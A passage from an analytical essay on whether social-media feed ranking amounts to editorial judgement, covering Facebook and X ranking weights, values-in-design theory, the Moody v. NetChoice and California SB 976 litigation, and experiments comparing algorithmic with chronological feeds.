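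The angry reaction has a similar history, which the *Washington Post* reported in October 2021 using documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee. From 2017 Facebook counted any emoji reaction, including the angry one, as worth five likes. In 2018 it cut the angry reaction to four. By 2019 its data scientists had confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. In 2020 the company cut emoji reactions to one and a half likes each. That September it cut the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. According to the *Post*, people then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and used Facebook as much as before.

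The September change is hard to explain without mentioning a judgement about content. All three emojis take a single tap and show that a post moved somebody, but Facebook decided that two of the feelings they express were reasons to show the post to more people and the third was not.

### What X has published

Twitter (now X) released part of its ranking code on 31 March 2023. No major platform had published its engagement formula before, according to a second Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan. Social Media Today listed a weight of 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, noted that a like was worth half a retweet. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives weights of minus 74 for negative feedback and minus 369 for a report.

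The release left out the trained model, many of its parameters and the data, so Sol Messing of CSMaP thought outsiders could learn little from it on its own. Musk had also promised to keep the code up to date, and Social Media Today complained in January 2026 that X had not done so. X did release a version in September 2025, but its weights were set to zero, so it did little to fulfil that promise.

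In January 2026 X published the code of its Grok-based system, xAI's *x-algorithm*, but again without the real weights. The social scientist Gregor Wiedemann, in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, called the new code less transparent than it might seem, because a trained model now controlled the selection. Anyone can find a suspicious rule by reading the code, but not a preference that a model learned from its training data.

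X went much further in August 2026 by publishing its weights. According to Pensler's *Auf GitHub*, Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, wanted outsiders to audit and criticise the code. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walkthrough of the code, counts about sixty predictions for each post. Copying a post's link, for example, has a weight of 20, forty times that of a like.

JOPR also corrects a common misreading of the weights, which were minus 234 for a report and 0.5 for a like. The weights multiply the chance that a particular viewer will report or like the post, not the number of people who already have, so one report does not cancel 468 likes, as people had concluded. Rare behaviours need large weights to have much effect. If the model puts the chance of a report at 1 in 10,000, the post loses 0.0234 points, about what it would gain from a 5% chance of a like.

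After adding up a post's score, the software applies more rules that people wrote. In the August version, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps about 44%. Posts by strangers still lose a quarter of theirs. The software can also lift one post by a little-known author to around fifteenth place to give it a chance of being seen. If two people follow each other, a predicted reply to an original post counts for 20 points instead of 5. X's staff had made a related change in July, moving replies from accounts that a user follows higher up (Moon, 2026, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*).

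X has kept adjusting these numbers. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by a user who reads every release with the help of Claude, lists the values in early December 2026. Some of them are comparable with the earlier ones:

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply between people who follow each other | 13.5 (any reply) | 20 | 20 |
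| "Not interested" | −74 (all negative feedback) | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |

Only the ratios between weights matter, because doubling every weight leaves the order unchanged. X's penalty for a predicted "not interested" rose four times between August and December, but the weight of a like rose too, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of 86 likes to 79. Compared with a reply between people who follow each other, it rose from 2.2 replies to 2.8. X had increased the penalty for unwanted posts relative to conversation and slightly reduced it relative to likes, and it is doubtful that anyone could describe that as a purely technical adjustment.

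These weights are consistent with X's statement that it had removed every hand-engineered feature, because a feature is an input to the model's predictions and a weight determines how much each prediction counts in the ranking. Even if the model perfectly predicted what each user would do with each post, people at X would still have to decide whether to prefer a post that gets a like to one that starts a conversation.

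People at X also decide what to exclude. JOPR found two sets of rules about which posts may appear, and the set for posts by authors the viewer follows has 26 fewer checks. One filter removes certain posts from recommendations to comply with Brazilian election law. According to Mick, a post that X has labelled as an insult aimed at someone never reaches the For You feeds of people who don't follow its author.

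### Which version launches

Engineers usually test a change by giving it to a random sample of users and comparing them with everyone else. Someone then decides from the results whether to launch it. The metrics used for that decision are in effect a second objective, and they can take priority over the one the algorithm optimizes.

Facebook once trained a model to recognise posts that were "bad for the world", using users' answers to surveys. It had found that the posts reaching the most people were more likely to fall into this group. Narayanan reports that the first version of the model suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often. Facebook then launched a weaker version. The company left it to survey respondents to judge what was bad for the world, but it decided how much of that material to keep after measuring the effects of both versions.

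Twitter's 2023 code contained markers for whether a post's author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk. The company's engineers said they used the markers only to collect statistics, and they soon deleted them. Wiedemann, writing for the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, takes the markers as a sign of favouritism. Even by the engineers' account, someone was checking how the system treated the two parties and Musk, the company's owner. That may have been a sensible precaution, but people wouldn't take it if they thought ranking had nothing to do with content.

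### Values in design

The idea that designers build values into machines is older than social media. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner described a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers had developed. The machine handled the fruit roughly, so breeders produced tougher, less tasty tomatoes. It was also so expensive that it made sense only on big farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner thought a long series of reasonable technical decisions had favoured one group at the expense of another, without anyone plotting against small farmers.

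Later work, often called "values in design", applied this to computers. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum distinguished bias that designers bring with them, bias that comes from technical limits, and bias that emerges only once people use the system. In 2000, Introna and Nissenbaum similarly argued that search engines systematically make some websites prominent and others invisible.

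This literature supports the second premise well, but it can't establish the conclusion without the fifth. A staircase favours people who can climb stairs, and its architect may deserve criticism for that, but nobody would call the staircase an editorial decision. Ranking differs from stairs and tomato harvesters because it determines what an audience reads and watches, which is what editors decide.

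In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) assume that recommender systems serve some values and ask how they could serve better ones. The paper has 21 authors, including employees of Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC. They define values as what a person or group considers important in life. They compiled their list from four earlier ones, then added and refined items with the help of about 40 people from companies, universities and charities. The values often conflict. If someone who seems to have an eating disorder asks for dieting videos, a system can protect them from possible harm only by overruling their wishes.

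They also explain why a company can't escape the problem just by avoiding harm. A rule against false stories doesn't determine which true ones a news recommender should pick, so the software still needs something to maximise. People who build these systems describe the work in this way, which is some evidence for the fourth premise, though it doesn't follow that their employers always choose with such values in mind.

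### Choosing behaviours, not messages

One objection is that engineers choose which user behaviours to reward, not which messages to promote. The engineer who gives a comment a weight of 15 has no view about swimming pools, but an editor who puts a story about the pool on the front page presumably does.

Some of the choices are plainly about messages, such as the penalty for clickbait or X's label for insults. Others are indirectly about messages. Mick found a rule in X's code, not yet switched on, that would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if it gets more than seven reposts for every hundred likes, or far more link clicks than usual. The rule only counts behaviour, but X calls it "negativity", so its engineers evidently had a kind of message in mind and were using behaviour to find it.

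A rule can amount to a policy about content even if it wasn't meant as one. Suppose the letters editor of a local paper always prints the letters likely to draw the most replies. The page will soon consist largely of arguments about parking. Readers would say she was editing it badly, even if they learned that she never considered who was right about parking.

But the objection does limit the argument. The letters editor favours quarrels without favouring either side, and a high weight on comments may well help loud people of every party. Critics who say that engineers pick which political opinions win need evidence about the opinions, not just a table of weights. The weights are better evidence that engineers choose the tone and format of what people see, which is part of editing, though not the part that most people are angry about.

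### Foreseen and intended effects

Another objection is that people can't have decided on effects they never expected. Facebook, for example, didn't set out to spread outrage in 2018. Although Narayanan is a critic of these systems, he gives this objection some support. He thinks engineers have very little control over the effects because they are trying to control something extremely complicated with a handful of weights.

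Philosophers distinguish what a person intends from what a person merely foresees. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the plan would have failed without the effect. A dentist who pulls a tooth foresees pain but doesn't intend it, because the extraction would succeed without it. By the same test, Facebook intended to get more comments, because the 2018 change would have failed without them. It didn't intend outrage, because the same number of comments without outrage would have met its goal.

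It is less clear whether Facebook foresaw outrage. According to the *Post*, an employee had warned that favouring "controversial" posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague had answered, "It's possible." So at least two people at Facebook had considered a similar risk, but this doesn't show that the people who set the weights expected outrage.

The objection is fairly strong when it concerns responsibility for outrage, but weaker against the claim that Facebook was editing. An editor who fills the front page with crime because crime sells may foresee, without intending it, that readers will overestimate the danger of burglary. We can argue about how far she is to blame for their fear, but the front page is still her decision. Facebook likewise decided deliberately to favor posts that people comment on and reshare.

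This reply also has a limit. If an editor printed only the letters that arrived in blue envelopes, not knowing that one political party had handed out the envelopes, it would be misleading to say that she had chosen that party's letters. The third premise therefore requires that people can find out roughly what a setting favours.

In an experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe (2003), people read about a company chairman who starts a programme purely for profit and says that he doesn't care what it does to the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% said that he had harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, only 23% said that he had helped intentionally. Critics of feeds may be making the same uneven judgement when they say that engineers "chose" outrage, since hardly anyone says that engineers chose the pleasant posts that feeds also promote.

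### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) used the phrase "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of saying who is responsible for a decision when many people contribute to it. Ranking software has this problem because one team trains the model, another maintains the filters, a third runs the experiments, and the person who proposed a weight may have left years ago.

Many people shape a ranking algorithm, which makes it difficult to name the editor. But reporters, section editors, lawyers and a night editor can all affect one newspaper page, and we still attribute the result to the paper. If Facebook has a procedure for deciding what to launch, it seems reasonable to attribute those decisions to Facebook.

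The objection is harder to answer when the changes are small and numerous. Suppose a company launches 200 changes in a row, and each one raises the share of quarrelsome posts by 0.3%. No one would stop a launch over such a small effect, but compounded, the changes raise the share by 82%. The company may have held a meeting about each change without anyone ever deciding to make the feed more quarrelsome.

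In that case the company chose to approve changes by a method that took no account of the quarrels, but it didn't choose the quarrels themselves. It could also have checked for slow effects, as companies do when they care enough about the answer. Narayanan mentions that Facebook once ran a year-long experiment on notifications and found that sending more of them raised engagement at first but lowered it in the long run. But he adds that some harms, such as damage to a country's politics, fall equally on users in both halves of an experiment and on people who don't use the platform, so comparing the halves can't reveal them. It isn't fair to say that a company chose an effect it had no way to detect.

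### Once the company knows

If a company keeps a setting after someone has measured its effect, it can fairly be said to have chosen that effect. Suppose the letters editor learns that one party is handing out the blue envelopes and carries on as before. She now foresees the party's advantage without necessarily intending it, since perhaps she just likes the colour. But she can no longer say she didn't know, so it is fair to say she has chosen a page dominated by one party's letters.

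In April 2020, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, a Facebook employee named Anna Stepanov presented Mark Zuckerberg with proposals for reducing misinformation and divisive posts. One was to stop giving an extra boost to posts that the software expected long chains of people to reshare. Facebook had already removed the boost for posts about politics and health. Stepanov wrote afterwards that Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider change, but would not launch it if it materially reduced "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), the company's measure of engagement. In effect, he was willing to reduce misinformation only if engagement fell little, and he knew he was making that trade. An editor makes the same sort of trade when choosing between a dry budget story and a footballer's divorce.

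A company that keeps a setting after such a finding isn't necessarily in the wrong. The finding may be weak. For example, often seeing angry faces and misinformation on the same posts doesn't prove that ignoring the faces will reduce the misinformation, although in this case it apparently did. Changing the setting may also do harm. Cutting the weight of comments to calm users down may bury the campaign to save the swimming pool. And somebody has to decide that an effect is harmful, which is also a judgement about content. A company could weigh all this carefully and keep the setting for good reasons, but it would still have made an editorial decision.

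The weight of five may have been a guess in 2017, when Facebook had little idea what effect it would have. By 2019, the company's data scientists had confirmed the pattern with the angry face, so it was hard to call the weight a guess any longer. But an angry face still counted for more than a like for at least nine more months, until Facebook set its weight to zero in September 2020.

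## Whether a personalised feed expresses a judgement or only mirrors its user

Engineers may give a comment the same weight when ranking posts for every user, yet no two users get the same feed. Feeds differ mostly because users have watched, liked and followed different things. Some people conclude that users fill their own feeds, and that a company that only reflects their tastes has made no judgement about the material.

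### Billions of front pages

In *You and the Algorithm* (2021), Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice-president of global affairs, argues that users and the algorithm make the feed together. He compares it to a dinner made by a couple. The user shops for ingredients by choosing friends, pages and groups, and the algorithm decides what to cook and how much of each ingredient to use. So, he argues, there is "no editor dictating the frontpage headline millions will read", and each of Facebook's billions of users has a separate front page.

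Clegg adds that polarising posts also circulate on WhatsApp and iMessage, which have no ranking algorithm, and that people should look at themselves in the mirror before they blame machines. He is right that people spread such posts unaided, but we can't infer from this how many more of them people see when software ranks their feeds.

Clegg's dinner comparison leaves more room for editorial judgement than it seems to. The user may buy tomatoes, cream and chillies, but the cook decides whether they become a mild soup or a very hot curry. Clegg accepts that Facebook's "decision makers" set the algorithm's parameters and decide which posts are acceptable. The comparison is also less accurate now than in 2021, when he could describe the News Feed as mainly posts from friends, pages and groups that the user had chosen. On TikTok's For You feed, or X's, many posts come from strangers, so the platform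 also selects much of the material.

Tech Policy Press' *Nick Clegg and Silicon Valley's Myth of the Empowered User* objects that Clegg assumes people are rational and make informed choices. Clegg partly agrees, admitting that users have little insight into why a post appeared or how to change what they get. A woman who chooses to add her cousin as a friend hasn't chosen how many likes a comment is worth when the feed ranks posts.

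One of Clegg's own examples fits badly with the idea that a feed only mirrors its user. During the pandemic, Facebook put links to official health information at the top of people's feeds, which he says directed more than 2 billion people to credible sources. He says Facebook had to supplement its ranking because doctors' advice will never be as engaging as celebrity gossip. This is hard to distinguish from a newspaper choosing a front-page headline, since Facebook showed people the links because it thought they ought to see them.

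In 2018 Facebook changed its feed to favour posts from friends and family. According to Clegg, people then spent 50 million fewer hours a day on the site, because pages run by media companies and celebrities post things that are "more engaging though less meaningful". Somebody at Facebook had to decide that what users valued mattered more than what held their attention, even if the new feed could be defended as a more accurate mirror of its users.

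### Newspapers, parades and shopping centres

In American law, the mirror became important because of a footnote in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the 2024 case about Florida and Texas.

Florida and Texas passed their laws in 2021. Florida's covers platforms with more than $100 million in annual revenue or more than 100 million monthly users. One provision stops them from pushing down posts by or about political candidates. The Texas law covers platforms with more than 50 million monthly users and forbids them to "censor" a post because of its viewpoint. It defines censoring to include "de-boost", so it applies to ranking as well as removal. Both laws also require platforms to give users reasons for removing their posts. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include the owners of Facebook and YouTube, sued. One federal appeals court blocked most of Florida's law. Another let Texas enforce its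 law, holding that platforms' content moderation is "not speech".

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Supreme Court, started from older cases in which a government had ordered someone to host other people's speech. The First Amendment limits such an order only if the host is expressing something of its own that the added speech would alter.

| Case | What the government required | Was the host expressing something? |
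|---|---|---|
| *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) | A newspaper must print replies from candidates it has criticised | Yes |
| *PruneYard v. Robins* (1980) | A shopping centre must let people hand out leaflets | No |
| *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1986) | A utility must enclose a consumer group's material with its bills | Yes |
| *Turner Broadcasting* (1994) | Cable operators must carry local stations | Yes, though the rule later survived |
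| *Hurley* (1995) | A St Patrick's Day parade must admit a gay and lesbian group | Yes |
| *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) | Law schools must let military recruiters hold interviews | No |

Kagan treated Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage like the newspaper and the parade in the Court's earlier cases. Both companies apply lengthy written standards on what to remove, label or demote. In one quarter of 2021, Facebook took down more than 25 million pieces of hate speech. Texas objected that the platforms carry nearly everything else. Kagan replied that the parade's organisers had also let in almost anyone, and the Court had still upheld their right to refuse one message. Texas also could not justify its law as a way to achieve a fairer balance of views, because a state may not impose its idea of balance on a private speaker.

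Four other justices joined this part of the opinion in full, but it didn't decide whether either law was constitutional. NetChoice had challenged the laws as a whole rather than their application to particular feeds, so it had to show that their unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed the constitutional ones. Nobody had worked out what the laws meant for services such as Gmail, Venmo or Uber. All nine justices agreed to send the cases back to the lower courts.

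In footnote 5, Kagan declined to address feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", without applying any independent standard of content. Justice Barrett asked about an algorithm that just showed each user whatever it predicted the user would like. She thought the answer might be different for such an algorithm but didn't give one.

Kagan wrote in *Moody* that Facebook and YouTube most often select and rank content by users' interests and past activities, so the platforms' written standards account for only part of how a feed is put together. *Moody* clearly protects that part, but it is much less clear whether the whole feed is protected speech.

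### California's "addictive feeds"

California passed SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, a few months after *Moody*. It bars online services from providing a minor with an "addictive feed" without a parent's verifiable consent. The Act defines such a feed as one made up of users' posts that the service recommends, selects or prioritises based "in whole or in part" on information about the user or the user's device. Search results and posts from creators the minor has expressly asked to see are exempt, so a chronological feed of followed accounts is probably legal. The Act also sets a default limit of an hour a day on addictive feeds, which a parent can change. These rules apply only to users the company knows to be minors until January 2027, when they extend to everyone the company hasn't reasonably determined to be an adult.

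California's definition covers any feed that responds even partly to its users. That is much wider than the category Kagan left open in footnote 5, which includes only feeds that respond solely to users. Nearly every large platform's main feed responds to users partly but not solely, so it meets California's definition but falls outside footnote 5.

NetChoice sued again and mostly lost. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held that the association couldn't challenge the feed rules on its members' behalf, because whether a feed is expressive depends on how its algorithm works and NetChoice had described only three of the six platforms it named. Judge Ryan Nelson wrote that personalised algorithms might express a platform's "unique message to the world", or might "reflect users' revealed preferences to them". The more an algorithm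 carries out human editorial directions, the more likely it is to count as expression. EPIC, a privacy group that had filed briefs supporting this outcome, stresses in *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation* the court's remark that *Moody* had "left open the outer limits" of which feeds are expressive.

The same judges blocked a different rule in the Act, which hid the number of likes from minors by default. They reasoned that a like count conveys something about a post, so the rule restricted speech because of its content. The result is slightly odd, because YouTube is speaking when it displays the number of likes under a video but might not be when it puts that video first because it predicts that a particular girl will like it.

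### What the companies say they are saying

After that ruling the companies had to sue separately. Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) argues that editors, pamphleteers and parade organisers have always chosen material with their audience in mind. A state couldn't forbid a newspaper to pick stories that interest local readers, and it couldn't make a bookshop arrange its books in random order, even if every book stayed on the shelves.

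Meta also relies on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law meant to stop drug companies from using doctors' prescribing records to market drugs to those doctors. Meta reads the decision to mean that a speaker may use what it knows about its listeners to make its speech more persuasive.

Meta adds that footnote 5 doesn't describe its feeds, because they don't respond solely to users. Meta demotes clickbait for every user. It tests posts by small creators on gradually larger audiences, and avoids showing several videos in a row on one topic. It also hides content from teenagers that they wouldn't see in a film suitable for their age. These practices support the claim that people at Meta hold views about what a feed should contain.

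A company that claims protection for a message needs to say what the message is. TikTok told the court that its feed conveys to users that a video is consistent with the company's values and that "we think you will find it informative and/or entertaining". YouTube's message was that the user would probably find the videos interesting and enriching. Meta's was that users' "particular interests and preferences are reflected" on its services.

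Meta's wording was unfortunate, because a judge who suspects that a feed only mirrors its user will notice the word "reflected". Meta also had to explain how its feeds were like newspapers edited by people, four years after Clegg told the public that Facebook's front page had no editor. The two positions are compatible, since Clegg was denying that one person picks one headline for everybody. But the company stressed its users' part in shaping the feed when critics blamed it for what people saw, and stressed its own part when a state tried to regulate it.

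### Filling in the blank

On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to stop California enforcing the feed rules against Meta, Google and TikTok. His reasoning in the *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) was roughly as follows.

The First Amendment protects an arrangement of other people's speech only if the arrangement itself expresses something, which chronological order, for example, does not. The three companies' messages all amount to "we think you will find this content interesting". But the companies leave the decision about what is interesting to models that use people's history and characteristics to predict what will keep them engaged. The feed is therefore "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

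The companies had an obvious reply, covered in the previous section, that their employees built the software, monitor it, and chose to make it maximise engagement. Davila answered with an example the state's lawyers had used at the hearing, the sentence "We show you ____ because we think it is interesting." In Davila's view, the companies wrote the sentence, but they don't fill in the blank, as an editor would. When a company bans nudity, by contrast, people have filled in the blank with "nudity". On this view, human involvement at various stages can't make a message expressive if it wasn't already.

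The companies also argued that moderation and personalisation are too entangled for a law to restrict one without the other. Davila disagreed. He described a system in which a company first applies written standards to decide which posts to remove or demote, then uses people's data to rank what remains. SB 976 restricts only the personalised ranking. Companies can still remove posts, and the law doesn't force them to publish anything they dislike, which was the problem with Florida's law in *Tornillo*.

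He also thought the two activities differed in kind, because moderation carries a "moral valence". A company that bans hate speech is telling its users that hate speech is bad. When TikTok shows a user a run of cat videos, nobody in its boardroom has decided that cats are good animals or that these cats are especially fun to watch.

He thought *Sorrell* didn't help the companies because the drug companies in that case already had a message, "buy our drug", and used the data to deliver it better. He could find no message here for the data to improve. He also rejected Meta's reading of footnote 5, writing that a feed doesn't become expressive as a whole just because it includes some moderation. Finally, he didn't think the Act violated minors' own right to receive information, because they can still search for whatever they want to watch.

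Davila stressed that the ruling was preliminary and that more facts could change the result. He has not held that feeds can never be speech, although some of his sentences sound as if he has.

### Can moderation be taken out?

Davila's separation of the two activities is more defensible than the companies suggested. The way software scores posts supports it. The order of the stages isn't a good reason for it, since in X's published code, for instance, filters for spam and violence run after scoring.

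In the simplified value function that Brown reproduces, the points for likes, comments and shares depend on the viewer. The clickbait penalty is based on the post and is the same for everyone. For a teenager, a company could replace the personal predictions with each post's general popularity and keep the penalty, which is close to what California asks for.

However, the company would lose one of its decisions if the software were no longer allowed to consider a user's interests. That function gives clickbait and shares equal and opposite weight, so a 20% chance that a post is clickbait cancels a 20% chance that the user will share it. The company has thus decided how interested a user must be in a doubtful post before the feed shows it, and it can't apply that decision without considering the user's interests. The product might also be quite different. Meta says the restrictions would make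 Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable", according to MediaPost's *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations* (2026). Meta has an incentive to exaggerate, but if the claim is even roughly true, most of what people recognise as Facebook comes from personal predictions rather than its written standards.

"Moral valence" is the weakest part of the order. In *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, the First Amendment scholar Clay Calvert (2026) asks why a judgement that content is bad deserves protection when a judgement that a user will find it interesting does not. He points out that Justice Kagan saw value judgements in the platforms' main feeds, which combine those judgements with giving people what they want.

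Newspapers offer many examples that support Calvert. An editor who picks the crossword, the cartoon or the funniest photograph of a cat makes no moral judgement, but she is still editing. Davila's test works better if it requires a view about the material, moral or not. His cat example still holds under this revised test, because no one at TikTok has a view about the cats.

Calvert also complains that the Act makes it harder for minors, who have free speech rights too, to find lawful videos that they want to watch. Davila's answer, that they can use the search box, isn't fully convincing, because a boy can't search for a hobby he has never heard of. California may still be entitled to impose this restriction, particularly since his parents can waive it.

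### The appeal

The companies asked Davila to reconsider or at least pause the law, and later in August he refused again, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. All three appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and on 10 September they pressed the court for an order blocking enforcement, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026). In his answer, filed on 6 October, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argued that personalised feeds are "habit-forming, addictive" and harm children in several ways, according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026).

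That argument is about harm, and it becomes decisive only if the judges agree with Davila that the feeds aren't speech, or find the harm serious enough to justify restricting speech. Some states have tried to avoid the speech question by suing over design. In July 2025 a New Hampshire judge let the state's case against TikTok go ahead because it concerned allegedly dangerous features of the app, not the information in it. But a feature that selects videos is hard to classify as only design or only information, and California's law directly targets selection.

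### The same face in different mirrors

Whatever the Ninth Circuit decides about speech, the mirror is also a claim about how feeds work, and there it runs into trouble.

In the example of the puppy and the swimming pool, a heavier weight on comments put the pool first, although the user and the predictions stayed the same. Both feeds reflected the user accurately, and the company decided which one to show.

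Behaviour is also incomplete evidence of what somebody wants. A man who is trying to give up gambling might still watch every betting video to the end. His viewing history would suggest that he loves them, but if asked, he would say he wanted them removed. Both are evidence about him, and a company that ranks by viewing time has chosen to rely on his history rather than his stated wishes. YouTube surveys viewers because clicks and viewing time gave it too crude a picture of what they want. Experiments are needed to establish how far people's clicks differ from their considered preferences.

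The Ninth Circuit's phrase "revealed preferences" comes from economics, where a choice reveals what a person prefers among the available options. In a feed, the software picks the options. Suppose a girl enjoys chess and cookery videos equally and finishes half of each. By chance the first video she finishes is about chess, and the software starts showing her nine chess videos for every cookery video. After 100 videos she has finished 45 about chess and 5 about cookery. Anyone who counted only the finished videos would conclude that she likes chess nine times as much. Competent engineers guard against this error by comparing completion rates instead of totals and by deliberately showing some unfamiliar material. But someone has to decide how much unfamiliar material to show, and her viewing still can't reveal whether she likes opera if opera never appears.

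The mirror claim is right in one important respect, since users largely determine how one feed differs from another. If a man's feed is full of football and his sister's is full of embroidery, it would be unreasonable to accuse the company of promoting football. But the differences between feeds don't explain what they all have in common. Suppose the algorithm weights comments heavily, and he gets arguments about referees while she gets arguments about whether machine embroidery is cheating. Their interests determined the subjects, but both got arguments because of the weight on comments.

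Davila could accept nearly all of this. He didn't deny that people choose the objective, only that choosing it expresses anything. Evidence that the company made a choice therefore refutes Clegg's broader suggestion that users create their own feeds, but it doesn't by itself refute Davila's order.

### "We think you will like this"

The companies still need that choice to count as a message. Mike Masnick, founder of the technology site Techdirt, thinks it plainly does. In *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), he argues that even a feed that only mirrors its user depends on the site's judgement about what the user wants, and that this judgement is an opinion, which the First Amendment protects. He adds that guessing what the public would like is a large part of what publishers do.

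Two assistants in a children's bookshop might each tell a boy "You'll like this" about the same novel, for different reasons. The first has read it and knows he likes dragons. The second hasn't read it, but the till records show that children who bought his last three books usually buy this one next. Both have said something to the boy, and a state would need a very good reason to forbid either of them to say it. Unlike the first assistant, though, the second has made a judgement about the boy without judging the book.

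A recommender system that ranks by predicted behaviour is much more like the second assistant. Masnick is right that the assistant's recommendation is a message and can be mistaken. But it isn't a view about what the book contains or whether it deserves reading, and Davila found that kind of view missing. TikTok's stated message did include one, that the video fits TikTok's values, but that view comes from its moderation rules, which California's law does not restrict.

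If every guess about demand counted as protected expression, the protection would also cover many ordinary commercial decisions. A supermarket puts chocolate by the till because it expects customers to want it, and hardly anyone would call a law against this censorship. Companies that run feeds can fairly reply that posts are speech and chocolate isn't. That difference explains why a law about what a feed may contain is suspect, but it is a less obvious reason to object to a law about which personal records a company may use to arrange a child's feed.

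Davila's fill-in-the-blank argument also has problems. The letters editor who always prints whatever will draw the most replies has written the sentence and left her readers to fill in the blank, so by his reasoning she isn't exercising editorial judgement. But the page is still her work, and a court would almost certainly protect it from a state that wanted to choose the letters instead. Davila's best answer is probably that California hasn't tried to choose them. Its law is more like telling her not to keep a file on each twelve-year-old subscriber and print a separate page to match.

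His division between moderation and personalisation also leaves out some of what companies do. Facebook's 2018 bonus for posts from people close to the user wasn't moderation, because a post doesn't break any written standard by coming from a stranger. It didn't simply mirror users either, if Facebook added it to show people more of their friends' posts than their clicks alone would have. Yet the software needed data on who each person's friends were to apply the bonus. If a company applied the same bonus to a fifteen-year-old's feed, SB 976 would probably require a parent's consent, even though the company would be expressing a fairly clear opinion about what belongs at the top.

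## What experiments show about design and user behaviour

The puppy, the swimming pool and the girl who liked chess were invented examples. Researchers have two main ways to test whether real feeds change that much when the ranking changes but the users stay the same. They can collect two feeds for one person at the same moment, one ranked by the platform and one by a simpler rule, and compare the posts. They can also give people different feeds at random for some weeks and then compare the groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference between them probably comes from the feed.

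The studies measure what people see, what they do and what they believe. A new ranking can change one of these a lot without changing another, so evidence that a feed contains more angry posts doesn't show that it makes people hate the other party.

### Two feeds for one person

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes a February 2023 study of 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that user followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

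The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers usually vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. According to the 2023 preprint, the tweets that Twitter's ranking picked were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations, and both more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers also said that these tweets made them feel worse about the other side, by 0.17. GPT-4's ratings of the same tweets followed a similar pattern, so the results don't depend only on how participants read them.

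The participants were younger than Twitter's users in general and more often Democrats. They also had to answer questions about every tweet, including those they would normally have scrolled past. Even so, the design deals with an objection that weakened many earlier studies: that people see angry posts because they follow angry accounts. Each participant had the same follow list for both sets of tweets.

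A comparison from that summer covers more of the feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 4,965 American users for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. Several hundred of these users let an extension record the first 100 posts they would see under each of X's two settings. Some of the categories below overlap because they describe both who posted and which way the post leaned.

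| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The rise in conservative posts is real but fairly modest, though it has received most of the attention. Liberal posts were still roughly twice as common as conservative ones under both settings. The fall in news is much bigger. If a newspaper cut its news coverage by more than half and filled the space with entertainers and activists, its readers would say it had changed its editorial policy, whichever party it endorsed.

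Both studies confirm the second premise of the engineering argument, that different designs put different kinds of posts at the top for the same users. Neither shows which of the engineers' choices caused the difference. X's algorithmic feed adds posts by strangers as well as reordering the rest, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the candidate sources, the weights and the filters.

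In the studies, the same person, with the same tastes, got two quite different feeds. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a feed only reflects its user's tastes.

### Amplified compared with what

Researchers often report such results as "amplification", a term that Twitter's staff helped establish. When the company introduced its ranking algorithm in 2016, it kept a random group of users on a chronological feed. Huszár and colleagues used this group, which still had nearly two million active accounts a day, for *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021). In six of the seven countries they studied, the ranking increased the reach of the mainstream right more than that of the mainstream left.

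Amplification is a comparison between two feeds:

amplification = (how often people see it under the ranking ÷ how often they see it under the baseline) − 1

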